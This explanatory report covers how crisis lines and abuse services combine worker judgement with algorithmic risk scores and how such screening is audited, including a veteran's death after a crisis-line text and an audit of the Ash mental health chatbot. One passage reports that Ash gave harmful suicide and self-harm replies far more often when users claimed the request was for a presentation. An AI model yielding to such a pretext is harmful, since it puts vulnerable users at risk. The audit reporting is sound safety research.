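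Whether the average result applies to a particular screening service depends on what information the workers have and what the score includes. Grimon and Mills cite the meta-analysis as suggesting that person-machine pairs do better when people have more expertise than the machine and know where their advantage lies. The Larimer teams met those conditions, since they had read the allegation and knew the score didn't include it. Grimon and Mills argue that keeping some information out of a score can help, because workers then know what they still have to judge. British police officers grading domestic abuse were in nearly the opposite position, since their grades were much less accurate than the predictions of a model based on police records. A force that let every officer overrule the model could easily do worse than the model alone.

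With a fixed rule, a worker doesn't have to decide when to trust her own judgment. The "either" rule, which flags anyone flagged by the worker or the score, can never catch fewer people than the better of the two alone, but it raises more false alarms. Averaging has no such guarantee. In Nashville it ranked patients better than the questions or the score alone, but at the Beijing hotline, averaging GPT-4's scores with the operators' caught no more cases than GPT-4 did alone.

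### When better triage makes callers wait longer

Combining human judgement with a score can identify more people in danger but leave fewer of them with help if the extra flags create a queue. *When AI Listens First* (2026) studies this with a mathematical model of a helpline where callers first talk to a generative AI system, which judges their risk, offers emotional support and passes some of them to a counsellor. In the model, more accurate triage does not necessarily improve outcomes after accounting for waiting and hang-ups.

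A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose 100 people call in an hour, 10 of them in serious danger, and counsellors can take 30 calls an hour. The AI system passes on seven of the 10, along with 20 other callers. Waits are short enough that all seven get through. An improved system passes on nine of the 10 and the same 20 others, so it is more accurate. But the counsellors' spare capacity falls from three calls an hour to one, and in a simple queue the average wait becomes at least three times as long. If a third of the callers in danger hang up during the longer wait, only six get through.

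Better emotional support from the AI system can also lengthen the queue for counsellors. Some callers may feel well enough to leave without seeing one, but others who would have hung up may stay on the line. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best design in the model puts all of the AI system's effort into either triage or support, depending on how effective each is and how much they reinforce each other. The model is simplified, and before applying these results a real helpline would need to measure things like how long its callers will wait.

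Limited capacity also changes which combination is best. In the earlier example, the worker flagged 110 people, 12 of them in danger. A service that can give only 110 strong responses can give one to everyone she flags. The "either" rule flags 248 people, 17.6 of them in danger. If the service responds to them in order of arrival, it will run out of responses before it gets through half of them and will reach about eight of the people in danger, four fewer than if it had relied on the worker alone. If it instead ranks everyone by the average of the worker's rating and the score, and responds to the top 110, it will reach about 16 if their errors are independent and about 14 if their ratings have a correlation of 0.5.

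## How screening is audited

To choose sensibly between screening by workers, by an algorithmic score or by both together, a service needs to know how often each method misses someone at risk. Few crisis lines or refuges will take part in a research trial, so most have to learn this from audits, which are reviews of past contacts by the service itself or an outsider. The contacts an auditor starts from largely determine what she can find.

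### Reviews after a death

In England and Wales, agencies hold a domestic homicide review when someone aged 16 or over appears to have died from violence, abuse or neglect by a relative, partner or member of the same household. Reviewers gather what every agency knew and look for missed chances to help. Publication can take years, so the lessons may concern a form or procedure that the police have since replaced.

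Police forces also report deaths to a faster national project, run by their National Centre for Violence Against Women and Girls and Public Protection (NCVPP). The project recorded 1,452 deaths in five years, including 641 domestic homicides and 553 suspected suicides of abuse victims (NCVPP, *Domestic Homicides and Suspected Victim Suicides 2020-2025*, 2026). Excluding the suspected suicides, police already knew 57% of the suspects as domestic abusers. They knew of no abuse by the other 43%, so they had nothing to grade and a better checklist would not have helped. In the full report of the same title, Hoeger, Gutierrez-Munoz and colleagues (2026) stress that the project is separate from the statutory reviews, which examine each death in more depth and cover all agencies.

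The police had known about the abuse beforehand in 88% of the suicides reported to the project. A force can report a suicide only if it learns of the abuse, and it is most likely to learn of abuse already in its own records, so the figure doesn't show that the police know about most abuse victims who take their own lives.

The studies in Dorset and Dyfed-Powys found that even when officers had assessed the case before, they had usually not graded it as high risk.

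A refuge that reviewed only its own clients' deaths would see very few of the killings in its area. The Nebraska Attorney General's Office reports that only one of 46 victims of domestic abuse deaths had been in contact with a domestic violence programme in the year before they died.

### A death after a text to the Veterans Crisis Line

Reviews are most useful when they reconstruct a single contact in detail. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs did this in *A Patient’s Suicide Following Veterans Crisis Line Mismanagement and Deficient Follow-Up Actions* (2023), which examines the case of a veteran who texted the department's crisis line one night in early 2021 and died by suicide soon afterwards. The conversation lasted 75 minutes. The veteran described a plan and, almost 20 minutes later, admitted to having just tried it out. The responder didn't ask what that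 meant. The responder also didn't ask about alcohol, although the veteran had mentioned wanting to get drunk, and didn't contact the relative who was in the house and was supposed to help keep the veteran safe.

The veteran stopped replying at 11:02 p.m., and the responder sent a last message at about 11:29. The autopsy put the death at 11:40. But the responder recorded a safety plan in the notes and wrote that the veteran had stayed in contact until the conversation ended normally.

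The crisis line's leaders could not compare the notes with the conversation because the line had kept no text messages since it began its text service in 2011. They decided they had too little information for a full analysis of the causes and began one only after the inspectors became involved, almost 11 months later. The inspectors could read the exchange because a relative gave them screenshots of 80 messages. Two senior staff members then read the transcript and both judged that the responder had failed to identify and address the veteran's plan and intent.

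The responder's regular job was to monitor the quality of other responders' work. The line had no process for monitoring staff who answered contacts on overtime, so nobody had checked this responder's own conversations between January 2019 and February 2022. A service has an incentive to find few failures when it investigates itself, and the inspectors also found that the director of quality and training had advised the responder before the interviews to "only answer the question asked".

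The inspectors could therefore explain how one assessment went wrong and why nobody noticed. Because they started from a death, they could not tell how often the line's responders underestimate risk. Even finding the same mistake in the assessments before several deaths would not show that it caused them, since responders may make it just as often when nobody dies.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *Veterans Crisis Line* (2025) reports that the line's own monitors found responders' questions about suicidal plans and intent inadequate in 18.9% of the contacts they rated on this point in fiscal year 2024. At that rate, reviewers would expect to find this failing in about two of every ten ordinary contacts, and about one in ten sets of ten contacts would contain four or more cases. Finding it in four of ten deaths would therefore be weaker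 evidence than it looks.

Reviewers could make a fairer comparison by mixing transcripts of people who died with those of similar people who survived, and rating them all without knowing who had died. This would also protect against hindsight, which makes warning signs look more obvious than they were at the time.

The crisis line reviews every suicide it learns of that followed a contact. Between October 2022 and March 2024 it listed 316, and it classed eight of them (2.5%) as critical incidents, meaning that its staff, technology or procedures had created a significant risk of serious harm. This percentage isn't a miss rate, because the line made the judgements itself and doesn't hear about every suicide.

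### Sampling the people nobody flagged

To estimate how many people its screening misses, a service has to check some of those it did not flag. Suppose it has 10,000 contacts in a year and flags 1,000, including 80 people in serious danger. An expert panel then reviews 300 conversations chosen at random from the other 9,000 and finds no missed cases.

This is less reassuring than it sounds. If the true share of missed cases among unflagged people is p, the chance that a sample of 300 contains none is

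(1 − p)³⁰⁰

When p is 1%, this chance is about 5%. The service can therefore be 95% confident only that the share is below about 1%, which could still mean 90 missed people among 9,000. (Dividing 3 by the sample size is a shortcut that gives the same 1%.) The screening's sensitivity could be anywhere from 47% (80 out of 170) to 100%. To rule out ten or more missed people, the panel would have to reread about 2,300 conversations without finding one.

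The estimate is also imprecise when the panel finds a few missed cases. If it found three in the 300, the best estimate would be 90 missed people, but the true number could plausibly be from about 20 to 260.

The panel's own mistakes can also outnumber the real missed cases. If it wrongly judges 1% of safe callers to be in danger, it will report about three missed cases in a sample of 300 even when there are none. A second panel should reread any apparent missed case. The service should also mix in some flagged conversations so that the reviewers don't know which grade each person originally received.

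A service can learn more from rereading the same number of contacts if it samples some groups more heavily than others. If each contact has both a worker's grade and an algorithm's score, the service can divide contacts into four groups, by whether each rating is high or low, and reread some from each.

| Who flagged the contact | Contacts | Reread | Found in danger | Estimated total in danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
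| Worker and score | 300 | 100 | 15 | 45 |
| Worker only | 700 | 140 | 4 | 20 |
| Score only | 700 | 140 | 5 | 25 |
| Neither | 8,300 | 830 | 1 | 10 |

The panel reread one in five of the contacts that only the worker flagged, so each case it found there that the score had missed counts as five. By these estimates, 100 people were in danger. The worker flagged 65 of them, the score flagged 70, and at least one of the two flagged 90.

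The bottom row takes by far the most work to check and gives the least certain result. One case in 830 is consistent with anything from one missed person to about 56. But the service can compare the worker with the score without knowing how many people both missed. The worker caught 65 people, including 20 the score missed, and the score caught 70, including 25 the worker missed. A service that can reread only 380 conversations can therefore skip the bottom row and still estimate what each method adds to the other, though not the sensitivity of either.

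These numbers are too small to show that the score is better, since the difference between four cases and five could easily be due to chance. The service could combine several years of reviews, or pool its reviews with those of similar services. The SafeUT researchers did part of this when they had their 65 disputed conversations reread.

### Listening to calls

Auditors can also check whether workers follow the service's standards, regardless of what later happens to the caller. The Veterans Crisis Line employs "silent monitors" who rate live or recorded contacts against 48 standards, and it aims to check 80% of responders at least once every two weeks. In fiscal year 2024 its monitors reviewed more than 43,000 contacts, probably about 4% of the total.

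A responder fails the standard on suicide risk assessment if she doesn't ask about suicide directly, or if she asks in a way that invites a "no", such as "you aren't thinking of killing yourself, are you?" Responders failed it in only 2.5% of the reviews where it applied. They did much worse on the questions that should follow, with failure rates of 18.9% for plans and intent and 12.3% for the caller's history and current access to means. Mishara and colleagues found a similar weakness at other American centres.

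Unlike other audits, live monitoring can still help the caller. GAO describes a call in October 2022 in which a monitor heard a responder put off a caller, who hung up. The monitor alerted a supervisor, and the responder contacted the caller again to make sure the caller was safe.

It is less clear whether monitoring improves later calls. The crisis line began sending responders short tips on the standards they failed most often, including a tip in September 2023 on the standard for plans and intent. The failure rate on that standard fell from 20.0% in the fiscal year ending that month to 18.9% in the next, a difference that could be due to chance.

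Monitoring calls by hand is slow, and software can do some of it. Imel, Pace and colleagues (2024) had people label all 193,257 statements in 476 crisis calls according to whether each contained a core element of risk assessment. They then trained a language model on some of the calls and tested it on others. This method audits the counsellor's work without considering how the counsellor rated the caller's risk.

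The model's agreement with human raters on whether the counsellor had done any risk assessment was 98% of the raters' agreement with each other. This is different from being right on 98% of calls. If two raters agreed on 90% of calls, for example, the model would have agreed with them on about 88%.

For specific elements, the researchers report F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with positive predictive value (PPV):

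F1 = 2 × sensitivity × PPV ÷ (sensitivity + PPV)

The model scored an average of 0.86 for whole calls and 0.66 for single statements. A model would score 0.86 if it found 86% of the calls containing a given element and was right in 86% of the calls where it reported one. The lower figure for statements matters less to a supervisor who only wants to know whether the counsellor asked at some point. Four of the eight researchers own shares in a company that three of them co-founded, so an independent test would be useful.

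Software like this is most valuable for choosing which calls a supervisor should hear. Suppose counsellors forget to ask about suicide on 500 of 10,000 calls, and the software classifies 95% of calls correctly whether or not the counsellor asked. It will flag 950 calls as missing the question. A supervisor who listened to those calls would find 475 real omissions, compared with about 48 in 950 calls chosen at random.

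But a counsellor can ask every question on the list and still misjudge the answers. The responder in the inspector general's case did ask about access to means, and the veteran disclosed a great deal. Software that checked only whether questions were asked might well have passed the conversation. Counsellors who know which questions the software checks for may also learn to recite them.

### Outside analysis of the Allegheny tool

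Auditors can also examine the score itself. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group analysed the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The group's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* says the ACLU became involved because the US Department of Justice was concerned that the tool disadvantaged parents with disabilities.

The tool raised the scores of parents who had used county mental health services, including for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. A parent can't remove that history from the records, so HRDAG argues that such facts cast "permanent suspicion" on a family. A parent with the same condition who had paid for private treatment would normally have no such record.

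HRDAG also lists family size among the factors. Part of its effect may arise because the tool shows the screener only the highest score in the household. The top three scores, 18 to 20, cover 15% of cases. If each child had an independent 15% chance of one of these scores, a family with one child would reach that level 15% of the time and a family with three children 39%. Siblings' scores are similar, so the real gap is smaller, but it would exist even if children in large families were no more likely to be harmed.

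An analyst can find problems of this kind without waiting for anyone to come to harm. But to learn whether a fact raises the score too much, and not just that it raises it, she would have to compare families with the same score, some with a mental health record and some without, and see whether their children came to harm equally often. HRDAG concludes only that the tool *could* be discriminating.

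HRDAG's summary also has mistakes or loose wording. It lists race as one of the tool's factors, but the tool does not use race directly. It describes the score as an aid to custody decisions, but the county shows the score to call screeners, not investigators.

The tool displays no reasons for its score, so a screener may not realise that an old mental health record has raised it, and then she can't correct for it. This weakens the defence that screeners make the decisions, which supporters of the tool can offer here and which Rittenhouse and colleagues use against other criticism of the score alone.

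HRDAG was independent of the county, but it worked for an organisation critical of such tools. In Spain, Eticas was also independent, but it had no VioGén grades to analyse. The people who run a system usually have the most complete data, and they have the strongest interest in a good result.

### An audit of 20,000 chatbot conversations

Slingshot AI had complete access when it audited Ash, its own mental health chatbot. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Beyond Simulations*. Four of the six researchers worked for the company and two for universities.

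The chatbot Ash has two safeguards. It is meant to recognise a risk of suicide or self-harm and suggest a crisis line. A separate classifier reads the user's messages and displays a banner with crisis contacts if it detects a risk. To look for failures, the researchers had another language model read 20,000 real conversations four times each. Clinical psychologists then read the conversations that this model had flagged but the classifier had not.

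| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Readings in which the auditing model had to see a risk | At least 1 of 4 | At least 3 of 4 |
| Flagged by the auditing model | 576 | 224 |
| Already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed by psychologists | 45 | 35 |
| User received no crisis contacts | 3 | 0 |

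The psychologists found 80 conversations in which the classifier had missed a risk, but the chatbot had given crisis contacts in 77 of them. The three failures all concerned self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the only sign was the abbreviation "SH" in the user's last message. The researchers report a failure rate of 0.015% across all conversations, or 0.38% among those the auditing model had flagged.

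The results on published test questions looked much worse. Ash gave direct answers to 11% of questions about suicide in one test. In another, it gave harmful replies to 0.4% of requests about suicide and self-harm, but to 10% when the user added that the information was for a presentation. Stamatis and colleagues conclude that developers should audit real conversations as well as run such tests.

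That is good advice, but the two sets of figures measure different things. The tests used the chatbot without its classifier, and their designers chose mostly risky questions. Nearly all the direct answers in the first test were to questions that clinicians had rated as medium risk or lower, including some harmless requests for statistics. In the real conversations, the researchers counted a failure only when the user received no crisis contacts, so a conversation in which Ash said something harmful but also gave a helpline number would have counted as a success.

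The low failure rate also depends on the auditing model. No psychologist read any of the 19,200 conversations that the model did not flag, so a risk that both it and Ash missed would not have been found. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that their rate is a lower bound. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged conversations would have helped, though finding no missed cases in 300 would not have ruled out about 190 among the rest. The December result is even harder to interpret, because the researchers sent the psychologists fewer doubtful conversations than in September, when the audit found all three failures.

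### What a service has to record

An auditor can later compare workers' judgments with a score only if the service kept the right records at the time. The service needs to record five things for each contact, or at least for a random sample of contacts.

| Record | What the auditor can use it for |
|---|---|
| The worker's own grade before she sees the score | To find whom she would have caught alone, and whether she later deferred to the score |
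| The score, with the answers or data behind it and the software version | To find whom the score would have caught alone, and whether the software calculated it correctly |
| The final decision, with reasons | To test which reasons for overruling the score are sound |
| The response the person received | To judge whether protection may have prevented the predicted harm |
| What happened to the person later | To check the grades against something other than another opinion |

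The software should lock a worker's initial risk grade before it displays the score, so that the record shows what she thought on her own. The service should also keep a copy of the data used to calculate each score, because it may later correct its records. In Allegheny, researchers found how many scores had been wrong by recomputing them and comparing the results with the scores screeners had seen.

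With the first two records and later outcomes, researchers could run the test for expertise that Alur and colleagues applied to emergency doctors. Outcome records will always have gaps, because a service seldom learns what happened to people it turned away or people who never called again. The service should record these outcomes as "unknown" instead of leaving the field blank, since an auditor may read a blank as "no harm".

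The original conversation or interview is also worth keeping, if the person agrees and the service can store it safely, because the notes in the veteran's case would have misled any auditor who had nothing else. But a refuge's records could put a woman in danger if her abuser obtained them. A service can reduce this risk by storing audit records under code numbers, keeping the names elsewhere and setting a fixed date for deletion. Callers may also say less if they know that the service stores their words.

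Some of this work is already formally required. Domestic homicide reviews are statutory in England and Wales, and NCVPP expects new guidance to rename them domestic abuse related death reviews. In the United States, an October 2021 Veterans Health Administration policy requires the Veterans Crisis Line to monitor responders' contacts. After inspectors asked about missing texts, the line planned to have responders copy and paste each conversation into its records from June 2022 until it had an automatic system. Neither the reviews nor the monitoring would record what a worker thought before seeing a score.

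A family may also never learn that an audit found a mistake. The Veterans Crisis Line had a procedure for telling callers or their families about serious failures. It withdrew the procedure in July 2024 after deciding that the underlying rules applied only to clinical services. Its officials concluded that the law neither required nor prohibited such disclosures. GAO recommended a new procedure, and the department agreed to convene a working group, with a target date of January 2026.
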